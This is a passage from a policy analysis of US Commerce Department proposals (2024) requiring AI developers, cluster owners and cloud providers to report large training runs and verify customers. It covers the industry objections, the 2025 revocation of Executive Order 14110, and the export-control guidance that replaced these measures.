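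Nearly all the cost came from the identity programs. In the high estimate, checking customers would cost $71.5 million a year and updating the programs would cost $72.8 million. Commerce assumed that each provider would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at about 20 minutes and $39 per account. It also allowed 20 minutes for each report on a foreign training run, which seems too short for a form that covers four years of security incidents.

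Commerce estimated the government's own cost at $409,200, but the calculation printed beside that figure comes to $1,023,000, based on 500 notifications, each taking two staff members ten hours at $102.30 an hour. The difference hardly matters to the federal budget, but it suggests nobody had checked the estimate very closely. Commerce did not estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked the data.

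### The objections from industry

Comments were due by 29 April 2024. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose nearly 400 members include cloud companies, submitted a comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, submitted a 39-page comment that criticized almost every part of the proposal and asked Commerce to withdraw it. Most of the coalition's members are small and medium-sized businesses, including web hosts, data centers and companies that manage domain names.

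The coalition's complaint about scope starts with the definition of an IaaS product, which covers services that let customers run software that is "not predefined". Commerce defined neither "software" nor "predefined". The coalition argued that the rule might cover blogging platforms, cloud storage and even websites with a comment box. The last example is weak, because someone who posts a comment is not running software on the website's computers. But the preamble expressly includes content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which relay internet traffic. Those services do not seem to fit Commerce's own definition. The coalition suggested a Census category with more than 17,000 firms as a better guide to how many companies the rule would affect.

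The coalition also said that providers could not tell how much checking was enough. Commerce had offered no list of accepted evidence and no safe harbor (steps that guarantee a company will not be penalized). The coalition argued that cautious companies facing large fines would demand documents from everybody, including Americans. This criticism is fair, since a provider can exclude an American customer from the rule only after deciding that the customer is American.

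The coalition's proposed solution would have gone too far the other way. For business services, it wanted providers to be able to treat anyone who signed up from a US internet address as a US person, and it wanted no identity checks for services sold mainly to individuals and smaller businesses. Elsewhere in the same comment, the coalition says attackers can easily hide their location with widely available tools. Under its proposal, a hacker could have used one of those tools to avoid the checks.

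On cost, the coalition compared Commerce's estimate of $39 per customer review with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500. Banks have to do much more than confirm a client's name and address, so the comparison is weak evidence. One member's estimate was better evidence. It said a small company would need a year of engineering work and upwards of $1 million to set up a program. Commerce had estimated that developing one would cost each company $9,440, all of it for 80 hours of a manager's time. Its tables include managers and lawyers but no engineers, even though many providers would have to rebuild their sign-up systems.

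### What providers can see

The most important objection to the AI reporting requirement came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which said that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers and so cannot know when someone is training an AI model. The coalition added that even if providers could look, they would lack the expertise to judge whether the model met Commerce's conditions. It asked Commerce to let providers rely on a customer's own statement about its model.

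Heim and colleagues had been more optimistic, concluding that providers could probably recognize large training runs without reading the customer's code. The two claims can be reconciled. A web host with thousands of small accounts may not know what each customer is doing. But renting 80,000 AI chips for three months requires negotiations, and the provider knows from its invoices how many chips the customer has and for how long. The companies able to supply such a cluster are also much larger than most of the coalition's members.

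A provider could not reliably judge whether an unfinished model would be good at finding software vulnerabilities. Whether it had to ask the customer therefore depended largely on technical conditions that Commerce had not written. A large provider could usually apply a compute threshold from its own records, but if the conditions were based on the model's abilities, the coalition would be right that the provider had to ask.

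Letting the provider rely on the customer's statement would have solved the provider's problem but undermined the rule's purpose. If the provider only forwards what the customer said about its model, the government gets no independent information. A narrower safe harbor could have worked better. The provider would report chips, hours and estimated operations from its own records, and could rely on the customer for everything else.

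### Whether the checks would work, and whether they were legal

The coalition cited the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the White House on communications security. In September 2023 the committee concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. It expected criminals to buy stolen identities, and it recommended that the government develop best practices before considering a mandate.

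This is strong evidence against using the rule to stop hackers, but it is much less relevant to the AI reports. The committee was examining the 2021 order, which did not cover AI training. A stolen credit card may pay for a week's server rental but will not pay for a frontier training run. Someone hiding such a run would need a convincing front company and a great deal of money, or could rent the chips from a provider outside the United States. The coalition warned that ordinary foreign customers would also switch to such providers to avoid the paperwork.

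Supporters had made their case mainly in the first round of comments, before the AI provision existed. Many wanted providers to keep customer records across a wide range of services, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Some opposed exemptions, which they thought would defeat the purpose of the order. Many also hoped the rules would help American investigators obtain data about internet domain owners, which had become harder to get since the European Union's data protection law took effect. The Motion Picture Association argued in February 2022 for a definition that would include web hosting and domain registration. These comments did not argue for reporting foreign training runs. That argument had come from researchers such as Egan and Heim, and their reasons applied to American customers as much as to foreign ones.

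Commerce justified the rule by saying that anonymous, easily replaced servers made attackers hard to trace. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network.

On legal grounds, the coalition argued that IEEPA covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so Commerce could not use it to make providers collect information from Americans. Commerce could reply that providers must identify their customers to know which ones are foreign. The coalition also cited the statute's protection for the flow of information across borders, which seems more relevant to a proxy service than to a company renting out AI chips.

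The coalition's objection to the interpretive rules was stronger. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can explain an existing rule without seeking public comment, but it normally has to seek comment before creating a new legal obligation. The technical conditions would have determined which training runs a provider had to report, which looks much more like creating an obligation than explaining one. Commerce weakened its position by calling the future conditions "binding" in its preamble. It could have avoided the problem by publishing them for comment, as the coalition asked.

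### No final rule

Commerce had classified the proposal as a significant regulatory action, so the White House's regulatory review office would normally have examined a final version before publication. It is unclear whether Commerce ever sent one. The AGORA entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the document collected in March 2025, still lists the rule as proposed. By that month, Trump had revoked the order that called for the training reports, but not his own 2021 order that called for the identity checks.

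## The proposed rule on quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

On 11 September 2024, more than seven months after the cloud proposal, BIS published a second proposed rule. It would have required quarterly reports from anyone who met its criteria, including companies BIS did not already know about, whereas the January survey had collected answers once from companies BIS selected. The proposal runs to about five pages, starting on page 73612 of volume 89 of the Federal Register, and is listed among the government's pending regulations as RIN 0694-AJ55.

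After a company emailed its report, BIS would have asked a round of questions of its own choosing, with short deadlines. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, wrote that companies would have to do little besides send "an e-mail or two" every few months, which fairly describes only the first step.

### Who would have to report

The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which BIS defined much as the cloud proposal defined a US person. The term included foreign branches of American entities, and BIS's definition of a company included universities, research centers and other organized groups.

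The reporting duty depended on who trained the model, not where the chips were. An American company training a model in Norway would have had to report. A French company renting chips in Virginia would not, although the cloud proposal might have covered it. An American company's subsidiary organized under foreign law also seems to fall outside the definition because, unlike a branch, it is a separate entity. BIS did not discuss whether a developer could avoid reporting by training its models through such a subsidiary.

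A covered person would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were connected by networking of more than 300 gigabits per second.

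The first trigger covered any AI model, not only dual-use foundation models. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, would have required a notice, although most of the questions BIS planned to ask would not have applied to it. The rule left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. BIS said it would address that threshold in a separate survey, but no such survey is known to have followed.

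BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition includes both pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the model afterwards, but it is unclear whether the operations used in each stage should be added together. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, it had either one reportable run of 1.1 × 10^26 or two runs that were both below the reporting threshold. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called the definition unclear and asked for a list of activities that would not count as training.

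### The new cluster test

BIS changed the order's test for clusters in three ways, without giving reasons. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center, and specified that peak performance be measured "without sparsity".

BIS specified that a cluster's computing capacity is measured without sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip part of a calculation when enough of the numbers in it are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows, but ordinary training rarely benefits from it. Without the clarification, owners might have disagreed by a factor of two about the capacity of the same cluster. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, the usual industry convention.

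Dropping the single-site condition broadened the test, because chips split between two data centers might count as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. But the rule refers to "data center networking", which could mean only the networks inside a facility. If it also included links between facilities, a large cloud company might have had to treat much of its American network as one cluster.

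The higher networking threshold of 300 gigabits per second narrowed the test by excluding clusters with slower connections. The number excluded depends on whether the threshold meant the speed of one link or the combined speed of all the links from one machine. A server with eight AI chips often has a separate link for each, so the two readings can differ by a factor of eight.

### How many chips the thresholds represent

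The fastest standard version of Nvidia's H100 peaks at just under 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and without sparsity, so about 100,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which some developers use for part of their training, so about 50,000 would be enough. The rule did not specify which number format to use.

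Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100s would need 90 days for a run of 10^26 operations, which implies about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At the faster rate of 10^15, the same 90-day run would take about 38,000 chips. The calculations below use 10^15 because it is a round figure and closer to the chip's published peak.

Consider an American developer that rents 16,000 H100s from an American cloud company and runs them at 40% utilization:

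16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 15.6 million seconds, or 181 days

The developer passes the threshold after about six months and has to report. The cluster's owner does not have to report, because the cluster's theoretical peak is 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, only 16% of the cluster threshold. Using the 8-bit speed for the cluster test would raise this to 32%, still far below the threshold. With the slower chip that Heim and colleagues' estimate implies, the run would take about nine and a half months, and again only the developer would have to report.

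### From the first email to the last affirmation

Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to identify the reportable activities the company planned for the next six months. BIS wrote in the preamble that reports would also cover the quarter that had just ended.

Suppose the developer decides in June to start its six-month run on 1 September. It emails BIS by 15 July. If BIS sends its questions on 1 August, the developer has 30 days, until 31 August, to answer. If BIS replies on 10 September that the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days, until 24 September, to resubmit them, and BIS can keep sending them back until they are complete. If BIS then asks for clarification on 1 October, the developer has seven days, until 8 October, to respond, though it can ask for more time.

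By then the run would be more than five weeks old. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions and did not let BIS delay or stop a run while waiting for answers.

The developer would send further notices in October and January, and one in April for the quarter in which the run ended. For each of the next seven quarters, it would have to affirm by email that it had no new activities, if that was the case. The last affirmation would be due 21 months after the April notice. The developer could then stop writing until it had something to report.

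BIS's questions had to cover four topics. Three matched the order's list for developers: training activities, model weights and red-team results. The fourth was other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

BIS could also ask about subjects beyond the four listed topics, which Bullock thought would give it extremely broad powers to gather information. It would need those powers to ask about clusters, because the four topics are mainly about models. The details that the order had required from cluster owners appear only in the rule's preamble. BIS surely meant to ask about them, but nothing on the list plainly covers the hardware of a company that owns a cluster and trains no models.

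Another problem is that the second trigger may not cover existing clusters. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, but the proposed rule covered the event of "coming into possession" of one. An owner that had completed its cluster before the rule took effect could argue that it had nothing to report. However, BIS wrote in the preamble that companies that "have developed" such clusters would have to submit information.

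### What a cluster report would show about a tenant

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as a requirement for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". However, the rule would have covered cloud providers only as owners of large clusters, and would not have required them to report on their customers. The cloud proposal would have required such reports, but only for foreign customers.

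If the same American developer moved to a newly built cluster of 120,000 H100s, the cluster's owner would have to notify BIS because the cluster's peak is 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. BIS would learn the cluster's location and capacity from the owner's report, but not how many of its chips, if any, the developer had rented.

Suppose the developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, but claims to have used 8 × 10^25 and therefore reports nothing. The real run would have taken about 48 days on all 120,000 chips, and the claimed one about 19. The owner's invoices would show the difference, about 139 million chip-hours instead of 56 million, but the report on the cluster would not.

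| | Developer's answers | Cluster owner's report | Owner's billing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the proposed rule | Yes, for a run above 10^26 operations | Yes, for a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | No |
| Who trained the model | Yes | No, unless the owner trained it | The customer's name |
| Location of the chips | Only if BIS asked | Yes, if BIS asked for the order's items | Yes |
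| Size of the run | More than 10^26; the exact total only if BIS asked | Only the most the cluster could do | An estimate from chip-hours |
| Red-team results and security of the weights | Yes | No | No |

The proposed rule would have let BIS add questions, so BIS could have asked the owner of the large cluster about its tenants. It could not have asked the owner of the 16,000-chip cluster under the rule, because BIS would have sent questions only after a notification, and that owner had no duty to notify. BIS would have needed to send that owner a separate survey or a subpoena.

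It is also unclear who would have to report a cluster leased entirely to one developer. A long, exclusive lease might count as coming into possession of the cluster, in which case the developer would have to report both the training run and the hardware. Getting all the information from one company would be convenient for BIS but would not help it verify the information.

Two commenters wanted BIS to close the gap. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed asking about each cluster's usage, security and emergency procedures as well as its location. Chaudhry's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, went further. It proposed that developers name the hardware they had used, that chipmakers report large sales, and that cloud companies report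 the type and number of their chips and verify the identities of large domestic customers. Chaudhry called this a "first cross-check" between the companies' accounts, with mechanisms built into the chips to provide a second one later.

Requiring developers to name their hardware would have been the least burdensome of these ideas. BIS would have known which cloud company to question about a run, even when the cluster was small. But catching developers that hid a run altogether would have required cloud providers to report on their domestic customers.

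### How many companies, and how much work

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected zero to 15 companies to report, all of them well-resourced technology firms. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per quarter. BIS planned to collect the information under an approval it already held for its industry surveys, and saw no need to revise that approval's overall estimates of cost and time.

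The range was low because, in BIS's view, virtually no model then in use had passed 10^26 operations. But outside estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at several times that threshold. No reliable count exists of the models above it today, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. BIS had expected more companies to qualify as the technology advanced, but noted that it could limit the number by updating the thresholds.

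Three business groups told BIS that its estimate of 333 hours was too low. CCIA called it a vast underestimate, and SIIA (2024) said its members' experience pointed to considerably more work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the time would go to coordinating the people who manage a company's computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast its customers' demand for compute, along with the lawyers who support them.

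The Chamber's explanation is plausible, but none of the three groups offered its own figure. If the true burden were ten times BIS's estimate, each company would spend about $670,000 a year at $200 an hour. The 16,000-chip run above would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour per chip, so reporting would add less than half a percent. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued more generally that the cost of compliance was minimal compared with the cost of building large models or running large clusters. The advocacy group was right about the money, but it is harder to say how much the work would have distracted a company's few safety and security staff, whom BIS's questions would have concerned most.

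### Quarterly, yearly or at once

All three business groups wanted less frequent reports. CCIA and SIIA suggested reports every six or twelve months, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted them once a year. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for reports every six months and for more time to answer questions. CCIA proposed allowing 60 days for answers instead of 30.

Each quarterly notice covered the next six months, so consecutive notices overlapped by three months. BIS could have switched to notices every six months and still covered the whole year, but it would have learned of changed plans later. A company that decided on a training run the day after filing a notice would not have had to report it for another six months. A yearly notice covering only the next six months would have left half of every year uncovered.

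Even with quarterly reports, BIS could learn of a training run only after it was over. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company could decide on such a run in late April, finish it in early June and first tell BIS on 15 July. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and suggested that BIS request extra reports between the regular dates. MIRI also wanted extra reports on significant unexpected developments and thought the schedule should depend on how long large training runs typically last.

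Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. But a developer that had expected its model to be good at finding software flaws could say that this ability was not unforeseen, so a duty to report specific test results above a set level would have been easier to enforce. It would have been simpler still to require a short extra notice whenever a company started a training run that its last notice had not mentioned. This would also have fixed the timing problem without making other companies report more often.

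The business groups had a better case when they asked what happens after the first report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. BIS wrote in the preamble that a company with no changes could send a simple notification, but the rule's text provides for a short affirmation only when a company has no reportable activities. CCIA asked BIS to let companies affirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation, which BIS could have done without losing any information.

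### Keeping the answers secret

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked how to collect and store it. Both supporters and skeptics of the rule criticized the proposal to take notices by ordinary email. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested that BIS publish an encryption key so that only authorized staff could read the messages. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA pointed out that sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another protects nothing if an intruder has access to the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software companies.

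Under the proposed rule, companies would have emailed only their notices and affirmations, and BIS would have given separate instructions for submitting the detailed answers. But a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could have learned from a notice alone that a company was about to start a very large training run. The critics were right about this problem, and BIS could have fixed it easily.

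Several groups also asked BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. BIS had already said it would treat the reports as confidential under section 705, so companies probably had this protection already and the statement would mostly have reassured them.

The harder disagreement was about sharing the information. CCIA wanted BIS to collect as little as possible. IAPS wanted it to pass safety and security information to other organizations under clear criteria, and perhaps to become a clearing house for it. MIRI suggested several levels of confidentiality. Each additional recipient would make a leak more likely, but an office that surveys industry for defense purposes may not be the best judge of a test result about biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy proposed regular meetings between BIS and the Defense Department's AI office to find out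 which innovations mattered to the military.

### Which tests to report

METR noticed that the rule's preamble repeats the order's specific subjects for red-team tests, such as biological weapons and self-replication, but the rule's text refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing". METR wanted the text to name those subjects, for cases where a developer had run such tests. It also pointed out a mistake in the wording, which referred to measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests. If a test measures how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon, improving performance would make the model more dangerous.

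Chaudhry asked for raw test data and unusual results as well as averages. A model that gives useful weapons advice in one conversation out of a thousand could look harmless on average. He also wanted anonymized profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer.

SIIA wanted fewer questions and more room to explain the answers. It noted that developers often add protections to the finished product as well as to the model, so a questionnaire about the model alone could mislead. It also said that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. SIIA's comment is one of the few clues to what BIS had asked in January. It referred to benchmarks that the January survey collected to assess general performance, and warned that companies could game them. It also asked BIS to focus less on a "pause" in development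 or deployment, which suggests that the survey had asked about pauses.

These requests conflict less than they appear to. BIS could have asked every developer for a few standard results and let each one explain them. Free-form answers alone would have been hard to compare across companies or quarters.

### Compute as the trigger

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued against using a compute threshold. The center, part of a Washington technology think tank, said a high-compute model could be harmless and a more efficient one dangerous. It wanted BIS to use performance thresholds instead and noted that NIST's draft guidelines already based risk assessments on a model's capabilities.

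The criticism of compute as a reporting threshold is partly right, but replacing it with performance would not have worked for this rule. BIS wanted to hear about training runs up to six months before they happened, when a developer can estimate a model's compute but cannot yet test the model. Performance could have served as a second trigger for finished models below the compute threshold, but many more companies would have had to test their models to find out whether they had to report. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an interim measure that BIS would revise. MIRI wanted regular revisions because better algorithms and adjustments after training can make a model more capable without a larger initial run.

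The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, where it may be unclear who owns or possesses a model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot list everyone who has a copy. But loose groups of volunteers rarely pay for training runs of 10^26 operations. BIS could have asked the organization that trained the model to state that the weights were public, without asking who else had copies.

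Companies also needed a common way to count the calculations in a training run. The proposed rule did not specify whether to include calculations that chips repeat to save memory, and including them may push a run over the reporting threshold. CCIA and SIIA both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers.

### Reports without an end date

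The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It repeated its argument that the DPA was an emergency law and also objected that the reports would be "ongoing and indefinite". This objection raises the question of whether section 705 permits a permanent reporting system, which the January survey had not raised.

Bullock conceded that the government had mostly used section 705 for single assessments of an industry, including one of the AI industry in 1994, but said that nothing in the act prevents a continuous survey. The wording supports his argument, since it allows the president to require reports and record-keeping "by regulation". Past practice supports it less, because an ongoing assessment looks much more like regulation than like a study. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and Bullock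 agreed that this would be ideal.

Bullock also thought a lawsuit was unlikely. Probably only a company subject to the rule could sue, and none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. These requests suggest that OpenAI was prepared to accept a narrower rule.

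### "Final Rule Stage"

Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course. BIS at least intended to finalize the rule. The government's fall 2024 regulatory agenda, which lists the rules that agencies are working on, placed both the reporting rule and the cloud proposal under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

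That label describes the next step an agency plans to take, and the agency can use it before writing a final text. Like the cloud proposal, the reporting rule would normally have gone to the White House's regulatory review office before becoming final. It is unclear whether BIS ever sent it. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS had sent an AI rule for interagency review in early December 2024, but that was a separate rule on exports of advanced chips.

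The spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published that September. The cloud proposal no longer appeared in the list. The order behind the reporting rule had been revoked more than seven months before the article was published, so the entry may have been left over from the year before.

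## The January 2025 revocation and the federal measures that followed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The same order revoked more than 60 other Biden orders on subjects including climate policy and federal employment. Trump gave no separate reason for including the AI order.

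Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, called for AI free from ideological bias, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The agencies had little to undo on reporting, because Commerce had only completed one survey and proposed two rules, and no company had a continuing duty to report.

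The complaint about barriers is a weak objection to section 4.2, which did not restrict what a company could train or release. Supporters of the reports had already argued that their cost was trivial compared with that of a large training run.

Neil Chilson made a better argument, warning that companies might keep their models below the threshold. But xAI must have planned Grok 3, which outside estimates put above the threshold, while Biden's order was in force. This suggests that the prospect of reporting was not much of a deterrent, although one model is weak evidence, especially since the quarterly rule never took effect.

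### What remained of each duty

Trump could cancel Biden's instructions to Commerce with a signature, but not the statutes that Commerce had relied on.

| Duty in Executive Order 14110 | Statute | What remained after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report on their models | DPA | BIS's power to survey companies it selects |
| Owners report large clusters | DPA | The same survey power |
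| Cloud companies report foreign training runs | IEEPA | The cyber emergency, but no order asking for these reports |
| Foreign resellers check their customers | IEEPA | The 2021 order on identity checks, without Biden's extension to resellers' customers |

The day after the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still have sent a new survey to developers, or to the cluster owners it had probably missed in 2024. The survey would have needed a purpose connected with the defense industrial base, but not a presidential order about AI. The bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added the quarterly reports to part 702 of title 15, which also contains the survey procedure, so in principle BIS could have finished that rule without Biden's order too.

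The instruction mattered a great deal in practice because BIS had cited the order as its reason for collecting the information, and the order's interim thresholds ended when it was revoked. BIS was unlikely to restart the same collection on its own just after the president had described its AI policies as barriers. Any survey after September 2025 would also have required Congress to renew the DPA.

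The outcome for the cloud duties was more complicated because Trump himself had signed the older of the two orders behind them, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. That order depends on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Barack Obama declared in 2015 and presidents have to renew every year.

Biden used the same emergency to issue another cybersecurity order in his last week in office. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, his message sending that order to Congress, cites the 2021 order as part of the emergency's legal history. Trump renewed the emergency on 27 March 2025. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025) lists the 2021 order among the steps taken to address the emergency and notes that Trump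 had revoked Executive Order 14110. The renewal ran for one year from 1 April 2025, after which the identity checks needed another renewal to keep their legal basis.

The cloud proposal's history shows that Commerce could easily have removed the AI reports, kept the identity checks, and still had a rule that carried out Trump's 2021 order. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, BIS sent its draft to the White House's regulatory review office on 16 August 2023, more than ten weeks before Biden signed the order that called for reports on AI training. The government's description of the draft that fall mentioned only the 2021 order. Commerce therefore probably added the training section during the review, which ended when the office approved the proposal on 19 January 2024.

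The 2021 order alone might not have let Commerce keep the training reports. Section 7, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, lets the department use all the president's IEEPA powers "as may be necessary to carry out the purposes of this order", and Commerce could have argued that a report on a model capable of cyberattacks served those purposes. But the order was about finding out who rented servers, and the training reports would have asked about chip types, expected completion dates and the protection of model weights. A court would have had good reason to doubt that these details were necessary for identifying hackers.

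### The proposed rules in the regulatory agendas

Revoking the order did not formally withdraw either proposed rule. Agencies normally withdraw their own proposals, and their plans usually appear in the government's regulatory agenda, known as the Unified Agenda.

The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025) dates the new administration's first Unified Agenda to 4 September 2025. The quarterly reporting rule still appeared under "Final Rule Stage" in this "spring" edition. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) defines this stage as covering rules for which an agency's next step is to publish a final rule "or to take other final action", which could include abandoning a proposal. For example, the list that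 Export Compliance Daily published includes BIS's plan to rescind a Biden rule on AI exports under the same heading.

That list did not include the cloud proposal in its proposed or final rule stages. An entry on "Cloud Computing Products and Services" appeared under "Proposed Rule Stage", but it belonged to a separate program that covers foreign technology in American supply chains rather than the customers of American cloud companies.

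A missing entry does not prove that BIS withdrew the cloud proposal. According to the Regulatory Information Service Center, the agenda lists two kinds of rule separately from active ones. "Long-term actions" are still under development, but the responsible agency expects to take no action on them for 12 months. "Completed actions" include both finished and withdrawn rules. BIS could have moved the proposal to either category.

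The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September, offers a little more evidence on whether either AI proposal was formally withdrawn. It lists nine completed actions by Commerce, and neither proposal is among them. The only BIS entry concerns firearms exports. A formal withdrawal could have appeared in the report, which includes at least one withdrawn proposal, the Agriculture Department's framework for salmonella in poultry. But the report covers only actions that counted toward Trump's deregulation targets, and BIS might have withdrawn a proposal without counting it.

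The same report counts 646 deregulatory actions across the government and five significant regulatory ones, so a new reporting duty would have been unusual. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on 31 January 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for every new one they issue. The order exempts national security rules, so BIS might have avoided this requirement, but few officials would have wanted to test the exemption on a Biden proposal.

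Two accounts of BIS's plans for 2026 mention neither proposal. MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026), a summary of the bureau's July agenda, mentions copper tariffs, drones and AI export controls. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also discusses AI export controls, but not quarterly reports or cloud customers. Both accounts are selective, so the agenda could still include either proposal.

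The quarterly reporting rule appears dormant. It was still formally active in September 2025, but there is no sign that BIS was working on it. The cloud proposal had dropped off the active list by then, and it is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew it. A future administration could revive either proposal without starting over, but it would probably have to ask for new comments, since the 2024 proposals described an industry in which almost no model had passed 10^26 operations.

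### Export controls and the cloud

For cloud providers, the federal government turned from reporting to export controls, which require a company to get a license from BIS before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. These controls work well enough for physical shipments of chips but are harder to apply to cloud computing, because a customer in China can use chips in Malaysia or Virginia without anyone shipping anything to China.

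In October 2023, BIS wrote that China might use rented computing to get around American limits on chip sales, and that the agency was still considering how to respond. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, describes the agency's eventual response, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule it published on 15 January 2025.

That rule created a new category of controlled technology for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used for developer reports. BIS presumed that certain cloud services would lead to the export of those weights. If an American provider let a Chinese company train such a model on its chips, for example, BIS could treat the transaction as if the provider were going to send the finished weights to China. The provider would need a license, which officials would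 refuse by default.

This would have been binding, and each license application would have given the government a record of a planned training run. But the applications would have covered only restricted foreign customers, not American developers using American clouds, and most would have been for runs that BIS was likely to refuse.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule. Also on 13 May, BIS published three guidance documents, including one on chips and cloud services used to train AI models.

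According to the policy statement on training, an exporter may need a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips or services will help train models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the work has a military-intelligence use or involves weapons of mass destruction. That knowledge may come from public information or from what the customer says. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that training a model for a Chinese customer is itself a red flag that an exporter has to investigate.

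Lawyers disagreed about how much the guidance changed. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought that rescinding the Diffusion Rule reopened the gap for cloud services, and that the policy statement mostly repeated existing limits on dangerous uses and users. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argued that BIS had "quietly" expanded its controls on cloud providers, perhaps beyond those in the rule it was dropping. The two readings are partly compatible. The guidance leaves a gap because it does not restrict ordinary commercial training for a Chinese customer, but the guidance also covers models of any size, while the Diffusion Rule's model controls had a compute threshold.

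The 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud provider in the earlier example to report the Singapore startup's rental of 80,000 H100s to Commerce, but the May 2025 guidance does not. If the startup's parent company is headquartered in Beijing, the provider has to look into what the model is for. If it finds a link to Chinese military intelligence, it may need a license. If it looks properly and finds none, the rental can go ahead without a report to BIS.

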